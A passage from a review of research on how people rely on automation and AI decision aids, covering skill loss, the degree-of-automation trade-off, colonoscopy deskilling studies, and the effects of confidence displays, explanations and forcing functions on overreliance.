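The physicians may have failed to correct the classification because it influenced whom they treated. In an invented example, a physician in the first experiment gives the drug to 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. On average, between 18 and 19 patients in the first group would recover, and between 13 and 14 in the second. The classification would then appear right unless the physician compared only the treated patients, whose recovery rate is 70% in both groups.

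In these experiments, no group of physicians received the same classification from a human. But Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, in experiments that did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument that a wrong label can mislead people regardless of its source.

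## Performance when the aid fails, and the loss of unaided skill

People sometimes have to work without an aid they are used to, because it has broken down or can't handle the situation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people the hardest part of the work and takes away the practice they need to do it.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators then have to check that the system is working and take over when it isn't. For this they need manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge thought automation undermines all three.

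An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may control it like a novice. They also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If the plant then responds oddly, they may not know whether the cause is the fault or their own clumsy control.

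Operators also develop knowledge of the process by applying what they know and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

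Operators can lose track of a plant's state within a single shift, but their skills probably take much longer to fade. Most experiments last a few hours, which is long enough to test whether operators keep track of the plant but too short to test whether they lose skill.

Bainbridge also applied her argument to decision support. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent", and that they react more slowly and less coherently than operators who work out the steps themselves.

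### The degree-of-automation trade-off

Later researchers turned part of this argument into a prediction about the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. A higher degree should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also make performance worse when the automation fails, because it reduces situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. Researchers call this predicted trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

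Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but their performance should suffer more when it fails.

If the prediction is correct, the best degree of automation depends on how often the aid fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid that diagnoses plant faults saves ten minutes per fault when it works and costs 30 minutes when it fails. Another aid also recommends a repair, which saves 15 minutes when it works and costs 200 when it fails. If p is the probability of failure, the average savings in minutes are

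diagnosis only = 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

diagnosis and recommendation = 15(1 − p) − 200p = 15 − 215p

The aid that also recommends repairs saves more time only if it fails in fewer than about 3% of cases.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, with a tie wherever two conditions did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. When only performance has ties, the formula is

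τ = (C − D) / √[P(P − T)]

where P is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and T the number that tie on performance. If an experiment tests three versions of an aid and only the most automated one is significantly better than the others, then P is 3, C is 2, D is 0 and T is 1, so τ is 0.82.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | p |
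|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The evidence for better routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. Only nine experiments measured performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, and five found it was worse with a higher degree of automation. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and workload rose in two experiments. The method ignores effect sizes, so it can't show whether the losses when automation fails outweigh the routine gains.

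Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which automation's drawbacks become severe. Six experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped select an action. Across these experiments, τ averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual work. The researchers suggest that people who still choose the action stay better informed about the system. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

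This boundary matters for decision support because it separates aids that diagnose from aids that recommend. But the figure of −0.90 is weak evidence for it. Judging by the results of the individual experiments, only two of the six measured return to manual work, and both came from the research group of Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment also compared these two kinds of aid, but it tested the effect of wrong advice rather than a complete breakdown.

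### Nuclear plant crews

Most of the 18 experiments used students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, which differed in how much they automated.

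Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which one valve stuck open. A later disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, involved the same valve again. Crews were supposed to stop the leak by closing another valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

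Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test and raised five objections. One was that the valve failed but the procedure system did not. An aid designed to help crews manage plant faults may well be more useful during one if it does more of the work. To test the trade-off, the experimenters should have made the procedure system unavailable, or had it suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition.

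This objection is partly right. Skraaning and Jamieson later explained that the procedure system couldn't continue while the valve was open, so the crews did lose some of its help. But people are more likely to notice that a procedure has stopped than that one of its instructions is wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about wrong advice, the failure that matters most for many decision aids.

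To measure situation awareness, the experimenters had operators rate how important various plant measurements had been after each scenario, then compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. An expert could also rate importance well from general knowledge of the plant. The rise in scores is therefore weak evidence that crews with more automation were better at following events.

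Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when the aid fails. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning report an earlier experiment that partly fills this gap. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. But the participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system, and were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators.

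The crews' ratings fitted the trade-off better than their performance did. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty carrying out the procedures. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Either explanation is possible, but the ratings do not show that anyone handled the failure worse.

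The remaining objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, which makes a large effect unlikely. But that figure assumes an effect of a particular size, and a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

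Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the degree of automation is a meaningful quantity in real work. Three experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation for a 1998 simulator experiment. In their presentation, Jamieson and Skraaning describe trying to confirm the sorting from records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people had to take over from them. Different formulas gave different answers, and the two researchers could justify almost any classification. If the degree of automation can't be measured in an existing control room, a designer can't use it to predict how the crew will perform.

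### What counts as a failure

Part of the dispute is about which events count as automation failures. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that both very narrow and very broad definitions make theories of human performance less useful. Most experiments use a narrow definition, in which an automated function suddenly stops or gives a wrong output for no apparent reason. Skraaning and Jamieson call these elementary failures and add two other kinds. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but receive false data, for example from a broken sensor. In a breakdown of interaction, the design doesn't suit its users, for example because it hides which mode the system is in.

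The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows why the definition of failure matters. The autopilot worked as designed but steered by false positions, so it did not fail on a narrow definition, though the result for the officers was the same as if it had.

A definition of automation failure can also be too broad. If it includes every bad outcome involving automation, the claim that people perform badly when automation fails becomes true almost by definition. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would still go further than Skraaning and Jamieson by placing failures within a whole system of people and machines. This may describe accidents better, but such failures are harder to reproduce in an experiment.

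Mica Endsley, whose work shaped much of the research on situation awareness, criticised the earlier nuclear experiment in her comment on the 2024 paper. Unlike Wickens and colleagues, she accepted the stuck valve as representative of many real automation failures, but she largely shared their other objections. She added that crews would hardly have been surprised after the first scenario, because every scenario contained a stuck valve. She also thought the crews had no competing tasks to draw their attention from the procedure.

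Skraaning and Jamieson denied that the crews had only one task, saying that problems accumulated and operators had to watch for other deviations while dealing with them. They also reported that crews varied widely in whether and when they found the solution, even in later scenarios. This variation shows that the task stayed difficult, but not that the fault still surprised the crews. A crew that expects something to go wrong will probably watch more closely than one whose system has worked for years.

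Endsley also cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58% of them as problems of lost awareness or of being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced crews lose track of automated systems. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one, and it doesn't compare degrees of automation, so it can't show that a higher degree makes such accidents more likely.

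More generally, she argued that the trade-off is a tendency rather than a law, and that its strength depends on competing tasks, display design and training. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the published model includes no such exceptions, and asked its defenders either to demonstrate it in realistic work or to revise it. Their demand is fair, because a model gives designers little guidance if any result can be explained by other factors.

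The nuclear experiments are good evidence that a higher degree of automation doesn't always make people worse at handling a failure, but they don't refute the narrower claim that people do worse when the aid itself breaks down or misleads them. Other tests with professionals are scarce. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment with 20 air traffic controllers, who did better with a reliable conflict detection aid than without one. With an unreliable aid, they tended to do worse than without one, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

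### Railway signallers during disruption

In *Impact of Automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson also tested experts. Six signallers from a large London signal box ran the same half hour of simulated traffic three times. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they could have trains follow fixed paths automatically. In the third they had Automatic Route Setting, which also decides the order of trains. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it.

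The simulator scored each run by comparing the trains with the timetable. Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9.

| Automation | Performance score | Workload before closure | Workload after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes set by hand | 75.2% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Fixed automatic paths | 81.8% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Automatic Route Setting | 84.8% | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Signallers scored highest on average, and varied least, with Automatic Route Setting, although two of the six did better with fixed paths. The difference between the two kinds of automation was not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may have come from sparing signallers the physical work of setting routes.

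The workload figures fit only part of the trade-off. Workload was lowest with Automatic Route Setting, even during the disruption, but it also rose most sharply with that system. Signallers had often sat back and watched before the closure, then had to become involved quickly. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect the mental effort of regaining an adequate picture of the traffic. They did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated method of doing so for signalling.

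The simulator gave only one score for each half hour, so the scores don't show whether the advantage of Automatic Route Setting shrank, disappeared or grew after the platform closed. The system also kept setting routes elsewhere during the disruption, while signallers blocked it from the affected track with electronic reminders, which are normally a safety device. The experiment therefore shows how experts handle automation whose limits they know, but it did not test what they do when the automation stops working. Even the evidence it does provide is limited, because there were only six participants and 15 minutes of disruption.

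### Endoscopists after working with AI

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people lose skill. Researchers can study this in colonoscopy, where hospitals have introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Hospitals can compare how well doctors find growths without the AI before and after its introduction. A common measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into bowel cancer.

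Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

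The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, and doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare to show whether doctors were missing more of them.

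The main weakness is that the study compares two periods and has no control group of centres without AI. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, a seasonal effect, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall in the detection rate. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reasons for the examinations also differed between the periods, and were unknown for 37% of patients.

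Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less carefully without them, rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. They had worked with the system for little more than three months. In the later period, 734 examinations used AI and 648 did not, so the doctors still did almost half of their work unaided. A skill built over decades seems unlikely to fade that fast with so much practice. Romańczyk suggested to Fortune (2025) that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. If so, the fall might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

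Whatever its cause, a fall of this size would not necessarily outweigh the benefit of the system. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that a hospital gains 8.1 points in the share f of examinations done with AI and loses 6.0 points in the rest. It finds adenomas in more patients overall if

8.1f > 6.0(1 − f)

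which is true when f is above 43%. The calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different patients and doctors. It also treats the loss as fixed, although doctors who use AI more may lose more without it.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same fall. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and the other seven were less experienced. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

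| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the 31% in Poland is therefore unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one is possible. At the lower end of the interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

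The trial is larger than the Polish study and followed doctors through a complete removal of the system. But it used a different AI system than the Polish study did, and it counted polyps by size, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. AI also didn't improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it. If they paid little attention to its marks, they had no strong reason to become dependent on them.

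The less experienced doctors benefited from AI while they used it. When they later worked without it, their odds of finding a polyp were 3% higher than at the start, with an interval from 21% lower to 34% higher. This result could hide a loss of skill, because junior doctors normally improve with practice. The trial had no comparison group that trained for the same time without AI, so it can't show how much improvement to expect from practice alone. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

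*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. It looks back at the later performance of six endoscopists and reports better results for those who had trained with AI than for those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. The study does show that skill loss is not the only possible outcome, since an aid that points out what beginners have missed may also teach them to see it.

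### Pilots and practice without the aid

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

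This result fits Bainbridge's concern about knowledge and awareness better than her concern about manual control. It is also the more worrying result for decision support, because the aids take over thinking rather than manual control. But the experiment tested the pilots only once, so it can't show how well they would have done these tasks earlier in their careers.

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Where that isn't feasible, she thought employers must provide simulator practice. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training also has to cover general strategies for solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators almost never have to step in.

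For users of decision aids, the equivalent would be to handle some cases without advice. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this preserves skill. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided and apparently got worse, while the experienced Norwegians used AI throughout one phase of their study and showed no clear decline. This is the opposite of what one would expect if lack of practice were the main cause, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to be evidence against regular practice.

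A better test would randomly assign experienced staff to use an aid for all, most or none of their cases, and compare their unaided performance on similar cases over a year or more. The group without the aid would show how much performance changes for other reasons. If the researchers also switched off the aid for several weeks at the end, they could see whether any loss soon disappeared, as it might if only habits had changed, or lasted until people relearned the skill.

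## Displays, explanations and training meant to improve reliance

An organisation that can't make an aid more accurate can still try to change how people use it. The organisation can tell users how often the aid is right, show them the aid's reasoning, ask for their own judgement first, or train them on the aid's mistakes.

Displays, explanations and training may help people tell right advice from wrong, or may only make them more or less likely to accept advice in general. In an invented example, people choosing between two answers accept 90% of right advice and reject 40% of wrong advice. A warning makes them more sceptical but no better at spotting errors, so they accept 80% of right advice and reject 57% of wrong advice. If the aid is right in 80% of cases, their accuracy falls from 80% to about 75%. If it is right in only half, their accuracy rises from 65% to 69%. Measures that make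 people more sceptical therefore look more useful in experiments where the aid is often wrong than they would be with a more reliable aid.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

The simplest intervention is to state the aid's overall accuracy. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), an article with Nikolos Gurney as first author, reports a study that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 participants. Stating overall accuracy, which the article calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Participants decided better when they saw how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

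An overall figure can improve calibration but not resolution, because it is the same for every case. If the plant operator in the earlier example had instead seen a figure of 55% for power supply faults, they would have had a reason to diagnose those faults without the aid.

The benefit when the AI was wrong doesn't prove that participants got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, since general scepticism would also help in those cases. Participants did not report understanding the system better, and Wang infers from this that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. A simpler reading is that people can use a percentage without knowing why it is high or low.

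An aid's accuracy on similar cases takes seconds to read, but someone has to collect past cases with known outcomes and decide which ones count as similar. Unusual cases have few precedents, so the estimate is less precise for them. If an aid was right in eight of ten similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be between 44% and 97%.

Even people who realise that an aid is poor may do badly with it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked 247 online participants to send delivery trucks to the most profitable regions on four maps. Each map came with a plan from a different simulated aid, and the plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible revenue. Participants could revise each plan before submitting it.

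Participants trusted the perfect aid more than the worst one, and tended to rank the aids by accuracy. But they performed significantly worse with all three imperfect aids than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the proposed plan, starting from it and changing too little. Someone who distrusts a plan may still not know which truck to move to improve it.

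The study had no unaided group, so it can't show that the poor aids did harm. Anyone who copied the perfect plan got a perfect score, so people given the other aids would have scored lower even if they had ignored them. The aid's accuracy explained less than 4% of the variation in participants' performance on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two.

### Confidence in each case

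An aid can also display its confidence in each recommendation, so that users check the doubtful ones. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter in which pilots flying in icing conditions saw a graph of the aid's current confidence. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But some rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. This was a good rule in that experiment, because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time.

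In a 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues tested showing users an aid's confidence together with information about how it reaches its advice, known as transparency. The 131 students chose uninhabited vehicles with help from a recommender that was 75% reliable. They had to compare how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it, and to allow for conditions such as rain. About half also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these words meant 90% and 60%.

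Each student did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the recommender weighted each factor. The high-transparency display added bar graphs of its calculations. If the recommender had not accounted for rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Time per correct decision |
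|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 11.9 s |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 10.7 s |
| Low transparency with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 11.4 s |
| High transparency with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 10.7 s |

Showing confidence information made no overall difference, although students did use it. When advice was presented as highly confident rather than somewhat confident, they accepted more of the right advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% against 74%). High confidence made them more inclined to accept advice but hardly changed their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

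Some shift was justified because highly confident advice was right more often. For students with this sensitivity, the formula gives a best criterion (c) of about −0.22 for somewhat confident advice and −1.22 for highly confident advice. Their averages were −0.23 and −0.53, so they handled somewhat confident advice about as well as they could but gave highly confident advice too little weight. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice, they would have been right in 90% of the missions where it was given, instead of about 88%.

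Displaying an aid's confidence may be more useful to people who are also doing another task. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms improved performance in experiments where participants had a second task, and suggest that people depend more on such cues when they are short of time. The students in their own study had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision.

### A nudge for physicians

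Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier tested physicians with flawed advice, combined overall accuracy and case-by-case confidence in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

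A randomly chosen group also saw a nudge, a cue meant to influence behaviour without restricting it. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks. A traffic light below it reflected the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. Under the registered design, red meant that this average was below the benchmark accuracy, green meant it was 100%, and orange meant it was anywhere in between.

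Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped in the trial, but the result averages scores across three flawed and three sound recommendations. If the nudge changed nothing on the sound ones, it raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed ones. It could also have raised scores by 20 points on the flawed ones and lowered them by five on the sound ones. In that case, if only one recommendation in ten were flawed, the nudge would lower the average score by about 2.5 points.

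The traffic light may also have worked better in the study than it would in practice. The researchers inserted the errors, and models that can solve a case may find such errors easy to flag. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the models rating its answers may make the same one, and one of the three raters was itself GPT-5.1. Physicians can read the light almost instantly, but those who heed a red one will need time to check.

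### Transparency about the aid's reasoning

In the 2024 experiment, transparency improved students' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their acceptance of right advice rose from 85% to 91%, while their rejection of wrong advice stayed at about 73%. If they had only become more willing to agree, that rejection rate would have fallen to about 61%. But they did not reject more wrong advice, even though the graphs contained visible traces of the recommender's errors.

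Without confidence information, high transparency raised the share of correct choices from about 82% to 86%. The same students had scored 84% in 20 practice missions without an aid, so advice with little transparency seems to have saved time without improving accuracy. High transparency saved about one more second per decision, and students reported a lower workload. The benefit of high transparency is unusually clear here, but it would be a poor reason to expect fewer accidents if most of the danger comes from wrong advice.

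Other experiments give mixed results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a 2021 study by Adella Bhaskara and others found that transparency made participants less likely to reject wrong advice and lowered their overall sensitivity. In a 2023 experiment by Isabella Gegoff and others, participants knew in advance how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. They may not have looked closely at the reasoning of an aid they expected to be right.

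In more realistic studies with experts, including nuclear plant operators, transparency has generally improved performance. But many of these experts supervised automation rather than accepting or rejecting individual recommendations.

Easier access to information does not necessarily help people judge advice. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conventional dashboard or a language model they could question about factory data. The language model lowered reported workload and saved time on the simpler tasks, but neither system consistently led to more accurate decisions.

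### Explanations that persuade

Written explanations give reasons for a particular recommendation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect people with and without medical training. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

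| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Relevant areas highlighted | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would be expected if they made people more likely to follow the AI in general. The written explanations still gave the best average accuracy because the AI was usually right. They improve accuracy over the answer alone as long as the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. If an error caused by wrong advice does three times as much harm as any other error, that threshold rises to about 80%, close to the 83% accuracy of the AI in the experiment.

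Explanations persuade people of wrong answers partly because the system produces them to fit its answer. The language model received the AI's diagnosis and wrote reasons for it. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the model wrote that one half of the shape did not match the other. This is a real sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too, and a reader without training can't tell how much it counts. The similar images have the same weakness, since the display included only images that shared the AI's diagnosis.

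Physicians seemed to resist this effect, but they had little accuracy to lose. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named possible skin diseases from photographs, and without the AI their first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues report that experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. Medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department. That comparison is better evidence that expertise helps than the physicians' results alone.

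*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

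Citations seem to work similarly. Chanda and colleagues asked their 46 physicians whether the sources the language model cited supported its answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

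Citations were a useful clue. The model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer, physicians usually abandoned their own correct answer. The researchers did not randomise the citations, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously. Few cases involved wrong advice.

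### Formats of explanation in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether the format of an explanation affects diagnostic accuracy. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

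Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the plain diagnosis. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
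| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. That is true compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning behind them was wrong, which suggests they were not checking the reasoning closely.

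The groups also received advice of different quality, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. This could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not a significant one on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues note that this last comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's support made a larger difference. A better experiment would keep the diagnoses the same and vary only the explanations.

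The reasoning also takes time to read. It averaged 189 words, three times as many as the plain diagnosis.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations have failed in many experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. If an AI explains its estimate of a meal's calories by listing the calories in each ingredient, a user who wants to check must estimate them all again, which is harder than accepting the answer. On this view, people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort, and an explanation helps if it makes checking easy.

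In a test of this, online participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its suggested path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

In the first of five experiments, with 340 participants, the drawn path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy and medium mazes. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the path than without it. Their overall accuracy also rose, which suggests that the path helped them tell right answers from wrong ones rather than making them distrust answers in general. In the later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer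 earned more money.

The argument is convincing for tasks like these, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in the medium mazes and did not find one. The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with an obvious flaw. In dermatology, checking the claim that a mole has an irregular border requires knowing what such a border looks like. The argument may also explain why the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study rejected no more wrong advice with transparency than without it. To notice a missing rain symbol, they had to compare the graph with the map, which was part of the work the recommender was supposed to save them.

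Regulators' demand that professionals be able to review the basis of advice is incomplete, because professionals will probably not read it if doing so takes as long as making the original decision.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, with procedures called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three. In one, users saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. In another, they had to decide alone and could then change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, to give them time to form their own view.

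*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) summarises the finding that forcing functions reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but users gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing functions also reduced acceptance of right advice. Much of the effect may therefore have been a general drop in reliance on the AI.

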